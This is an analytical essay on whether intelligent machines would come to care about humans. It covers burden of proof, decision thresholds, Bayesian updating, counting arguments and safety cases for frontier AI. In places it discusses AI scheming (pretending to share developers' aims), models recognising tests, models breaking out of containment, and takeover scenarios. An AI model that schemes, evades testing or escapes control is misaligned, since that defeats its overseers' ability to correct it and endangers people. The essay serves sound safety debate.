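It would be hard to build a generally intelligent system without exposing it to human concern. Removing sermons and philosophy books from the training text wouldn't be enough, because concern also appears in ordinary writing, such as a story in which a boy brings a dog indoors or a recipe that warns guests about nuts. If researchers removed every passage that showed concern, the model might learn too little about people to be generally intelligent. They could instead avoid human writing altogether and train a system on mathematics, simulated physics and games it played against itself. That might produce a system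 that excels at specialized tasks, but nobody knows whether it could produce general intelligence.

Varying the amount of moral content would be more practical than removing it all. Researchers could train models of several sizes on text with different amounts of it and check that models of the same size performed equally well on unrelated tasks. They might find that both explanations in the table are partly true. A more capable model could learn more about kindness from the same stories, just as a better student learns more from the same textbook. Concern would then grow with capability, but only in models trained on such stories.

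Studies also need to control for post-training. Researchers could compare models of different sizes before they are trained to be helpful, then give them all identical post-training and compare them again. At present, outsiders mostly compare finished products from companies that don't fully disclose how they made them.

Another kind of test would check whether concern lasts once it stops being useful. Researchers would first train a system to help others, then continue its training on tasks where helping earned nothing or slightly reduced its reward. If the system soon stopped helping, it had helped only as a means to a reward. Almost any habit lasts for a while, however, so the researchers would need a comparison. They could also train the system to prefer blue tiles to red ones, make this habit as strong as helping at the start, and stop rewarding both at the same time. If helping outlasted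 the preference for blue, and did so by a wider margin in more capable systems, that would be evidence that intelligence helps sustain concern a system already has, but not that intelligence can create concern.

The results would mean little if the model detected that researchers were watching or could copy an answer from its training data. Researchers could address the second problem by inventing creatures that show distress in ways no human has ever described. For example, the creatures might turn pale blue and spin slowly when the temperature falls, and the model would have to infer from their behaviour that they were suffering. If it then kept them warm even though this hindered its own task, with no instruction or reward for doing so, it would be doing more than repeating what people say about familiar animals such as dogs. To find out whether its intelligence was responsible, the researchers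 would still need to run the same test on an equally intelligent model trained without any descriptions of kindness.

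## Who has to prove what

Nobody has run a test like that, so each side tends to tell the other to prove its case. Ben Goertzel did so in October 2010, when he was building a general AI system called OpenCog. He had recently been director of research at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

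Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Eliezer Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the idea, so he pieced one together from four premises. The first was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second was that human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. The third was that an AI that reached a certain level would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. The fourth was that, unless its design was provably friendly, it would then probably have no respect for our right to exist. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if you accepted the premises, but he found the first reasonably plausible and was much more doubtful about the other three.

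He thought enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would stop a machine from squashing other beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. He also insisted that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

Goertzel says his conversations with people from the institute nearly always went the same way. Someone would tell him that his system would almost surely kill everyone, and he would ask why. They would say that the argument was complicated but that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. He would reply that he had read it and ask whether anyone had set the argument out systematically. They would say that nobody had found the time.

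Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who was by then running the institute, returned to the dispute in early 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel described a class at Rutgers University in which guest lecturer Anna Salamon had said that a superhuman AI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders worked from an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a machine friendly-looking goals and bring it up among people. She then said the risk was at least above zero, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry.

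Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit it was an intuition. Muehlhauser more or less chose the last. He said the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing.

Goertzel's own views don't all meet the standard he set. He told Muehlhauser that a highly intelligent machine, free to revise its goals, would be very unlikely to end up wanting to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, because such a goal was "out of sync with the Cosmos". He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this view and, to his credit, called it an intuition. He also pointed out that the institute had no rigorous argument that such a machine was possible. That was a fair complaint about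 the institute, but it was no reason to agree with him.

Armstrong made the same demand of the other side. In a note at the start of his paper on the orthogonality thesis, he said he was arguing against the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would consider the paper a success if it forced people who think this to offer positive arguments for it instead of assuming it. Goertzel and Armstrong can both be right, because each was addressing people who had made a claim.

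### What each side can fairly demand

People who make a claim should support it, and nobody else has to accept it until they do. Without this rule, anyone could win an argument by making claims faster than others could refute them.

The fact that nobody has disproved a claim is no reason to believe it. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one reader maintained that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because a machine without it would miss too many opportunities to cooperate. As others raised objections, he kept suggesting ways in which cooperating with humans might still benefit the machine. A critic compared him to a detective who picks a man at random from the phone book, calls him and announces that he has no alibi, when many other people in the book have none either. The comparison was a little harsh, since the gains from cooperation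 are some reason to believe the claim, but the critic was right that surviving an objection doesn't make a claim probable.

People who deny that intelligence brings empathy also have to support their claim. Someone quoted in the same discussion called it "the obvious truth" that possible minds include every combination of intelligence and empathy. The reader who believed in empathy replied that he found this neither obvious nor true, and he was entitled to ask for an argument. Armstrong later supplied one, based on AIXI. He then said that we could treat the thesis as established for theoretical agents until somebody produced a goal that no efficient machine could have, with strong arguments for why. That would have been unfair without the argument he had just given. Once someone has given a decent reason, opponents have to answer it rather than repeat that the matter is unproven.

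People can also avoid arguing for a claim by calling it the default. Some of the institute's defenders called catastrophe "the default case". One explained that bees will sting you if you knock down their hive without a protective suit on. Another said that untested software nearly always has bugs, so a self-improving AI would probably have them in the part meant to stop it from killing us. A critic in *Ben Goertzel* complained that the phrase was too vague for anyone to attack. The comparison with software is a real argument, because programmers have long experience of bugs, but the word "default" adds nothing to it, or to an optimist's claim that machines will be kind by default.

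Under these rules, the demand "prove that empathy won't emerge" is fair if the other person has said that it won't, or almost certainly won't. He can't inspect every future machine, but he can still give reasons, just as we can deny that a coin will land heads fifty times running without tossing it. The demand is unfair if he has only said that we shouldn't count on empathy, because he would then have to disprove a claim that nobody had supported.

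It is fair to ask for proof from anyone who claims that general intelligence will bring empathy with it, and from anyone whose plans depend on that claim. A developer who makes no effort to build in concern for others because he expects it to emerge by itself is relying on the claim, even if he has never stated it.

Someone who says "we do not know" has less to prove, but they are still making a claim about the evidence, and it can be false. Tobacco companies kept saying nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer long after the evidence was strong. In the case of AI, the missing evidence is easy to identify, since nobody has tested a very capable system that learned nothing from human morality. But Rafizadeh's point that nobody has observed a superintelligence weakens confident hopes as much as confident fears.

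### When finding nothing is evidence

The philosopher Douglas Walton pointed out that some arguments from ignorance are reasonable, despite their bad reputation. If a railway timetable lists no train at three in the morning, there probably isn't one, because timetables are supposed to list every train. In 2007, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treated such arguments as a matter of probability. Failing to find something is evidence against it to the extent that we would have expected to find it if it existed.

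Suppose you think there is an even chance that your cat is in the house. A thorough search would find her nine times out of ten if she were there. If you search thoroughly and don't find her, the chance that she is in the house falls to

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09.

A glance round the kitchen might find her only one time in ten when she is there. If you glance and don't see her, the chance that she is there falls only from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.47.

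So far, the search for machines that come to care on their own has been cursory. Yoshida and Man's agents were too simple for anyone to expect much of them, and the training that makes commercial models considerate would hide any concern that arose on its own. The lack of a clear case therefore counts only slightly against the emergence claim. The good behaviour of early models is also weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because those models were too weak to do much damage whether or not they cared about anyone.

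### Believing and building

We can suspend judgement about whether a machine would care about us, but a company still has to decide whether to build it. A forager who is 95% sure that a mushroom is edible can reasonably believe that it is edible and still refuse to eat it. She doesn't have to prove that it is poisonous first. She needs to be surer to eat it than to believe it is edible, because if she is wrong, eating it will poison her.

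A simple calculation shows how sure a developer would need to be. Let p be the probability that a machine would have the kind of concern that protects people. Suppose that building it brings a benefit B if it has this concern and a loss L if it doesn't, and that waiting costs nothing. The expected value of going ahead is pB − (1 − p)L, which is greater than zero only if

p > L/(L + B).

If L is 99 and B is 1, the developer should go ahead only if p is above 0.99. A developer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the machine will be kind should therefore not build it, even though kindness is the likely outcome.

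Goertzel thinks that delaying advanced AI also harms people. Many people die every day, and he expects advanced AI to help cure disease and greatly extend life. When someone told him that developing it without being certain it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust, he replied that avoiding beneficial AI because of speculative worries amounted to killing his grandmother.

This argument belongs in the calculation as part of B. About 150,000 people die each day. Suppose, generously, that a kind superintelligence would end all these deaths at once, and that developers could make it safe by waiting 18 months. Going ahead now would save about 82 million people if the machine turned out to be kind, but would kill about 8 billion, including Goertzel's grandmother, if it turned out to be indifferent. The loss is nearly 100 times the benefit, so even on these assumptions, the developer would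 need to be about 99% sure that the machine would be kind.

A longer delay strengthens his argument. If safety took 30 years instead of 18 months, B would rise to about 20 and the threshold would fall to 99/119, or 0.83. But L counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent should use a larger L, which raises the threshold.

Waiting may also be dangerous in itself. Goertzel suspects that unaided human minds can't manage the other technologies we are creating, and that AI might be our best protection. A reader on LessWrong worried about rivals. With too little rigour, he thought, disaster was certain, but with too much, somebody less careful would finish first. If waiting costs W, going ahead is the better choice when pB − (1 − p)L is greater than −W, which gives

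p > (L − W)/(L + B).

On the scale used here, a W of 10 is about a one-in-ten chance that something else kills everyone during the delay. It lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.89. Deaths from ordinary illness shouldn't go into W, because B already includes them.

If a developer were certain that a rival would otherwise build a machine that killed everyone, W would be 99 and the threshold would be zero. This makes "somebody else will build it" a powerful argument, and every developer can make it about the others. If they all agreed to wait, waiting would be less dangerous for each of them.

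The calculation also clarifies Goertzel's dispute with Salamon. Her claim that AI would almost surely destroy humanity needed strong evidence. Her advice to be careful needed much less, since even a 5% chance of extinction is a good reason not to build a machine if the loss is 99 times the benefit. But having a good reason to be careful doesn't make her first claim more likely to be true.

### Testing small systems first

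Developers have another option besides building a superintelligence now or doing nothing. Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. People could then use what they learned to decide together whether to continue or pause.

Testing can make up for insufficient confidence. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a machine would be kind and needs to be 99% sure. A test that always passes a kind machine, and catches an indifferent one nine times out of ten, would be enough. If the machine passed, the probability that it was kind would be

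0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.995.

If the test caught only half of the indifferent machines, the result would be about 0.974, and the developer should still not go ahead.

A demand for evidence before building a superintelligence therefore needn't stop research, since developers would need research to meet it. But it is hard to know how good a test is. A small system might behave well only because it was too weak to gain from behaving badly, and a clever one might recognise that it was being tested. People who accepted the Scary Idea also feared that early systems would improve themselves out of control. Goertzel thought this very unlikely until a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. Early systems haven't done this, but some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken out of the environments meant to contain them, so developers need to take precautions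 even when testing.

### Whether large stakes can justify any fear

A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that if a big enough loss can shift the burden of proof, anyone could stop anything by imagining a disaster. The reader cited a debate about climate change. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that if we are unsure of our models of a risk, the expected cost of an extreme disaster can become infinite, and he concluded that we should spend more to prevent one. Jim Manzi replied that, by this reasoning, someone who knew nothing should spend all his money on the most mysterious risk he could think of. The reader added that the same argument would work for murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners.

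The vacuum cleaner example is fairly easy to answer with the threshold formula. If a new model could exterminate humanity, its makers would need to be more than 99% sure that it wouldn't. They are much surer than that, because they know how it works and earlier models have done only trivial harm. The stakes determine how sure we need to be, but they aren't evidence that disaster is likely.

However, the objection works against anyone who treats the loss as infinite. The threshold is then 1, which rules out anything that carries the slightest risk of extinction, including selling a vacuum cleaner and doing nothing. The objection also works against people who consider only the disasters that support their view. Goertzel imagined aliens who are waiting for humans to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. We could just as easily imagine aliens who will eat us if we don't reach 333 in time. We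 have no evidence for either story, so neither gives us a reason to become more or less intelligent.

So a person with a frightening story needs a reason to think it more likely than the opposite story. The reasons are much better for AI than for the aliens. Developers have already built systems that pursue a goal in harmful ways nobody intended, and the arguments that intelligence must bring concern have large gaps. This doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, which was Goertzel's complaint, but it makes it hard to be 99% sure that an AI would become kind by itself.

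### Where institutions have put the burden

In 2023, OpenAI's position was close to Goertzel's. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said it would release less powerful systems and learn from them, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It thought stopping the development of general AI forever was neither possible nor desirable.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, put the burden of proof on the builders. Its signatories, including Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Under this rule, critics wouldn't have to show that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

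A safety case is a more detailed way of putting the burden of proof on the builders. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

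"Acceptably safe" is a lower standard than the proof Goertzel objected to in 2010. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, because a mathematical proof depends on assumptions about the physical world and "friendliness" is too vague to define precisely. A safety case needs only good evidence and a sound argument. An aircraft maker, for example, can give good reasons to trust a wing without proving that it will never break.

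OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

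OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further at the United Nations Security Council that month. He said that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

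None of this achieves much if developers judge their own cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the November proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published figures come from internal code and outsiders can't check them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

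Other critics think such demands stop useful work. Goertzel argued in 2010 that responsible development means proceeding carefully and openly while experiment and theory advance together. He opposed halting until everyone was satisfied about philosophical questions that probably have no solution. This is a serious objection to the 2025 statement, because scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying something close to it. The signatories can reply that their proposed ban covers only superintelligence, so researchers could still learn from weaker systems and use them to treat disease. But the ban might never end if those systems turned out to be a poor guide to superintelligence.

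Altman concedes in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that safety cases and monitoring have real costs and will slow progress, but he says that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping. OpenAI also complained in November that it had paused work on its most capable models without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

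Companies have so far accepted only short delays. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. If this also delayed a superintelligence that would end all death, about 6 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

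A developer who expected concern for people to emerge by itself would struggle to base a safety case on it, since nobody knows how to check for it reliably. OpenAI's September guidelines rely instead on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring what they do. In November, the company added that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond our understanding. If that is right, proving that a machine cared about us wouldn't be enough to justify building it.

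## How to assign a probability without direct evidence

A developer who needs to be 99% sure that a machine would be kind has to estimate how likely that is. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Some people conclude that, without evidence either way, the chance must be 50%.

The principle of indifference gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to expect one more than another. If the outcomes are that the machine has moral concern or that it has none, each gets 1/2. But somebody who knew just as little could list four outcomes: no concern, concern only for its own kind, concern for all sentient beings, and concern for humans in particular. Each would get 1/4, so the chance of some concern would be 3/4, and the chance of concern that includes humans would be 1/2. A pessimist could split "no concern" into 97 outcomes,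 one for each goal an indifferent machine might have, such as making paperclips or counting sand. The chance of some concern would then be 3 in 100, and it would differ from the earlier figures only because the outcomes were divided differently.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen invented an example of the same problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides of 1 centimetre or less. But the cubes' volumes range up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with 1-centimetre sides has a volume of 1. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of the cubes are that small.

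Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a die lands on each face a sixth of the time because people designed it to, not because the principle of indifference holds. If we gave equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to balance on a corner far more often than it does.

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to fix the principle by applying it only to the quantity that explains the others. If the factory's machinery sets the length of the sides, for instance, we should treat lengths as equally likely and calculate the volumes from them. To apply this rule to a machine's concern for others, we would have to know what explains its goals, which is much of what we are trying to find out.

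### Counting possible minds

Pessimists sometimes rely on a similar argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives a typical version, in which a superintelligence will have one of a vast number of possible goals, very few of which are compatible with our survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training selects strongly for those few, the machine will probably have one of the others. Anna Salamon used a short form of this argument when she told Goertzel that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly.

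Belrose and Pope dispute a closely related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. On this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

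Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Suppose researchers train a neural network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs, and the network sees 992 of them. Enormously many rules give the right answers for those 992 and nonsense for the rest. Among the rules that fit the 992, those that get even half of the other sums right make up a share too small for standard software to calculate. If training picked a rule that fits the 992 at random, the network would fail at new sums. In practice, networks trained this way do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

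Networks can also learn the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and his colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. They found many such networks, often very similar to good ones. The bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, so training evidently favours some outcomes very strongly.

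A count of possible goals gives a probability only if we know how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only one includes concern for people. If all are equally likely, the chance of concern is 0.1%. If training makes that one goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. If training makes it 100,000 times as likely, the chance is about 99%.

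Several people defended counting in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay. One argued that a proper count already allows for the way networks learn. A simple rule, such as addition, corresponds to many more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one does, so counting settings instead of rules correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. The same kind of count might still show that few settings produce a machine that aims to help people, because that aim is very specific. And a machine clever enough to scheme would give the right answers during training whatever its goal, so its answers wouldn't reveal that goal.

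Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted in this way. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it favours heads by about 60 to 40. The commenter also described a system trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the system learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training games was enough to fix this, although countless stranger rules would have fitted those games too. This result is encouraging, but the system was far too simple to scheme, so we can't infer from it how a schemer would respond to training.

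Belrose and Pope are right that the number of bad goals shows very little by itself. But they put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and refuting an argument for a claim doesn't make the claim almost certainly false. They have some other reasons. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose output changes gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it saw a chance to escape. Still, this seems too little evidence to support odds of 999 to 1 against scheming.

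This view doesn't support the emergence claim either. On this view, an AI's "goals" are just patterns in its behaviour, learned by imitating its training data. If so, a kind machine would be kind because its data contained kindness, not because it was intelligent.

### Choosing what to compare a machine with

Forecasters usually start from similar cases in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and those drivers are the reference class. A narrower class, such as young drivers of sports cars, would give a different estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that there is never one clearly correct class. The choice of class can change the estimate far more for an unprecedented machine than for a driver.

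Social animals suggest a fairly high starting probability. Many of them help some of their companions, and humans, the only generally intelligent species we know of, show a good deal of concern for others. But nearly all the best-studied examples are mammals and birds, which have a long evolutionary history of caring for their young.

Ordinary software suggests a starting probability close to zero that general intelligence would bring empathy, because no spreadsheet or chess program has developed concern for its users. But no such program has been generally intelligent either.

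Trained language models are the reference class closest to the machines people are likely to build next. They usually act considerately, but this may be entirely due to deliberate training and the human writing they learned from. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to prefer this reference class to evolved animals. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model plausibly acquires concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training, so these concepts may shape what it comes to want. This is a reason for optimism about models trained on human writing, but not for thinking that intelligence alone would bring empathy.

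People on both sides can rely too heavily on one reference class. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting their predictions with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. Optimists who argue from human kindness also rely on evolution. titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by today's AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe the wrong technology. The polite behaviour of today's models is also evidence about the wrong technology.

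We can combine the classes by weighting each by how much we trust it. In the invented example below, three people agree about what each class suggests but trust the classes to different degrees. The second column gives the chance that intelligence usually brings concern on its own, if that class is the right guide.

| Reference class | Chance it suggests | Asha's weight | Bruno's weight | Carla's weight |
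|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved social animals | 60% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Ordinary software | 2% | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Language models, allowing for human influence | 20% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| **Combined chance** | | **21%** | **36%** | **10%** |

Asha's result is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.21. Bruno's is more than three times Carla's, although they know the same facts. Because each has shown how they reached their number, they could argue usefully about whether future machines will resemble animals or software in the ways that matter.

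### How far evidence should move us

Asha rounds her starting point to 20% and then learns that a new language model behaves well. She thinks the chance of this was 0.9 if the emergence claim is true. If it is false, human data and training could still make a model behave well, and she puts that chance at 0.8. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her credence should now be

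(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22.

Her probability has hardly changed, because she expected a well-behaved model almost as much if the claim was false as if it was true. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

On the same assumptions, seeing a model behave badly would change her credence more. Bad behaviour has a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her credence would fall from 20% to 11%. The same reasoning may apply to the models that broke into other systems, unless they misidentified those systems as part of a test.

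Ten well-behaved models may provide little more evidence than one. If each were independent evidence, the ten likelihood ratios would multiply to 1.125<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.2, and Asha's credence would rise to 45%. But the models learned from much of the same writing, and their developers used similar methods. If human data made the first model behave well, it probably made the others behave well too.

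Concern in a capable system that had never learned from human data would be much better evidence. Suppose Asha would expect to find it with probability 0.7 if the emergence claim is true, and 0.05 if it is false. Finding it would raise her credence to

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.78.

If researchers ran the experiment and found no concern, her credence would fall to (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 7%. Before the experiment, she should think there is an 18% chance that they will find concern and an 82% chance that they won't. The average of her two possible credences, weighted by these chances, is still 20%, so although she can expect to learn something from the experiment, she can't expect it to make her more optimistic.

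The 0.05 is appropriate only for a careful experiment. If some human writing had slipped into the training data, or if the researchers might easily have mistaken some other behaviour for concern, she might put the chance of the same finding at 0.3 even if the claim is false. The finding would then raise her credence only to 37%.

### Adding up the routes

So far Asha has treated the emergence claim as a single hypothesis, but a machine might come to care about others through reasoning, through modelling other minds, or because cooperation benefits it. Suppose each route has a 20% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance that at least one works is about 49%. If either all three work or all three fail, that chance is only 20%.

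The routes do share some premises. Concern that comes from modelling other minds and concern that comes from cooperation both have to last after the machine has learned that our pain does it no harm and that it no longer needs our help. Suppose there is a 40% chance that concern of this kind would last in a very powerful machine, and that each of the three routes depends on this. If it would last, each route has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

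0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35.

However many routes of this kind we add, the total can't rise above 40%, because they all fail if the concern wouldn't last.

The route through moral reasoning differs from the others because a machine that had discovered a moral truth, and acted on it because it was true, wouldn't stop merely because it had grown powerful. But like the others, this route requires that the machine's concern cover human beings and lead it to keep them alive. A machine that cared only about other machines, or that turned us into something happier, would fail this condition whichever route it had taken.

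Some routes may also work against each other. Millidge's mechanism works best in a learner that confuses another's pain with its own, while moral reasoning is more likely to work in a mind that rarely makes mistakes. If no machine could take more than one route, we would add the three chances and get 60%. Using that figure without checking that 20% is justified for each route would be a mistake, because listing many alternative routes can make a conclusion look likely, just as dividing an argument into many necessary steps can make it look improbable.

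### Whether slight concern would be enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even very little concern for humans might be enough for a machine to spare us. He made the argument in comments on two essays by Nate Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

Soares thinks a superintelligence with no concern for us would kill us without ill will. It could use living things as fuel, or enclose the Sun to collect its energy, leaving Earth to freeze. It might also want to stop us from building a rival, since we would have shown that we could build a superintelligence.

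Christiano replies that sparing us would take very little of the machine's resources, which he estimates at between a billionth and a trillionth in total. The machine would have to expand a little more slowly to keep Earth habitable, and he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Even a very slight wish for us to survive would therefore outweigh what it would gain by killing us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on many things they barely care about.

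In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. That is true, but Christiano claims that a very small reason is enough when the sacrifice is tiny. Arnault might well give $77 to somebody he liked a little.

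Christiano has several reasons to expect an AI to care at least a little. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and he thinks they would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. He expects most minds to have a messy collection of preferences, which makes it more likely that kindness is among them. Yudkowsky had argued that kindness was unlikely by listing about ten accidents of evolution and culture that made humans kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if so many things can contribute to kindness, other minds will probably have some of their own causes for it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate kind people and to appear kind. Christiano thinks the chance that an AI would care slightly could be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

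He accepts that training could remove this concern if it continued long enough in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage. He also allows that one example is not much evidence, but he thinks our guesses about the space of possible minds are even weaker evidence.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He mainly doubts that this would save the people who exist. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. A machine might similarly prefer an improved version of humanity to the original.

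*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists other ways in which slight concern for humans could go wrong. A machine might grant every human wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might protect us forever but hold us to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms are people and build a paradise for them. Its concern for us could also mix with its other preferences, as a conservationist who loves nature might still want to get rid of the parasites.

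Christiano thinks this misunderstands how kindness usually works. When people try to help a creature and see that it hates what they are doing, they generally try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its welfare to see that it would rather not die. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved slightly towards thinking that a machine might keep existing people alive but distort them.

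Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about whether a machine that cared slightly about people would keep them alive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both think there is a 50% chance that a machine would care slightly. If Christiano thinks such concern would keep people alive 80% of the time, he gets a 40% chance that slight concern saves us. If Soares thinks it would do so 5% of the time, he gets 2.5%. Even if Soares raised his chance of slight concern from 50% to 85%, his answer would rise only to about 4%. To agree, they would need to settle whether slight concern usually includes letting others live in their own way.

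In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers only cases in which AIs have already seized power against their developers' intentions. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which he rounds to 70%. After adding other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover itself, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

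A commenter objects that a slight preference may get no resources at all. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. A billionth of everything a superintelligence could reach might be a whole galaxy, and the superintelligence might always prefer some other use of a galaxy to saving us. Greenblatt replies that by a slight motive he means a superintelligence's willingness to give up about a billionth of its resources for us. That answers the objection, but it makes his 85% harder to defend, because he can no longer count a machine that would like us to survive but always prefers to use the resources for something else.

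Even if Christiano is right, his view only partly supports the emergence claim, since some of the concern he expects would come from human writing and from training that rewards kindness. He also thinks slight concern might not save us if rival AIs were at war, or if a weak AI had to kill many people to take power. He was arguing against people who put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at 99%, and he puts it at about 50%.

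### One number, a range or no number

All these estimates rest on guesses, and people disagree about whether to express such guesses as numbers at all. The best reason to give a single number is that we have to make decisions that depend on the probability. A developer who builds a machine because she expects it to be kind is acting as though the chance of that is high enough to justify building it, whether or not she writes down a number. If she does, other people can ask where it came from. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that numerical forecasts let us track who has been right about AI.

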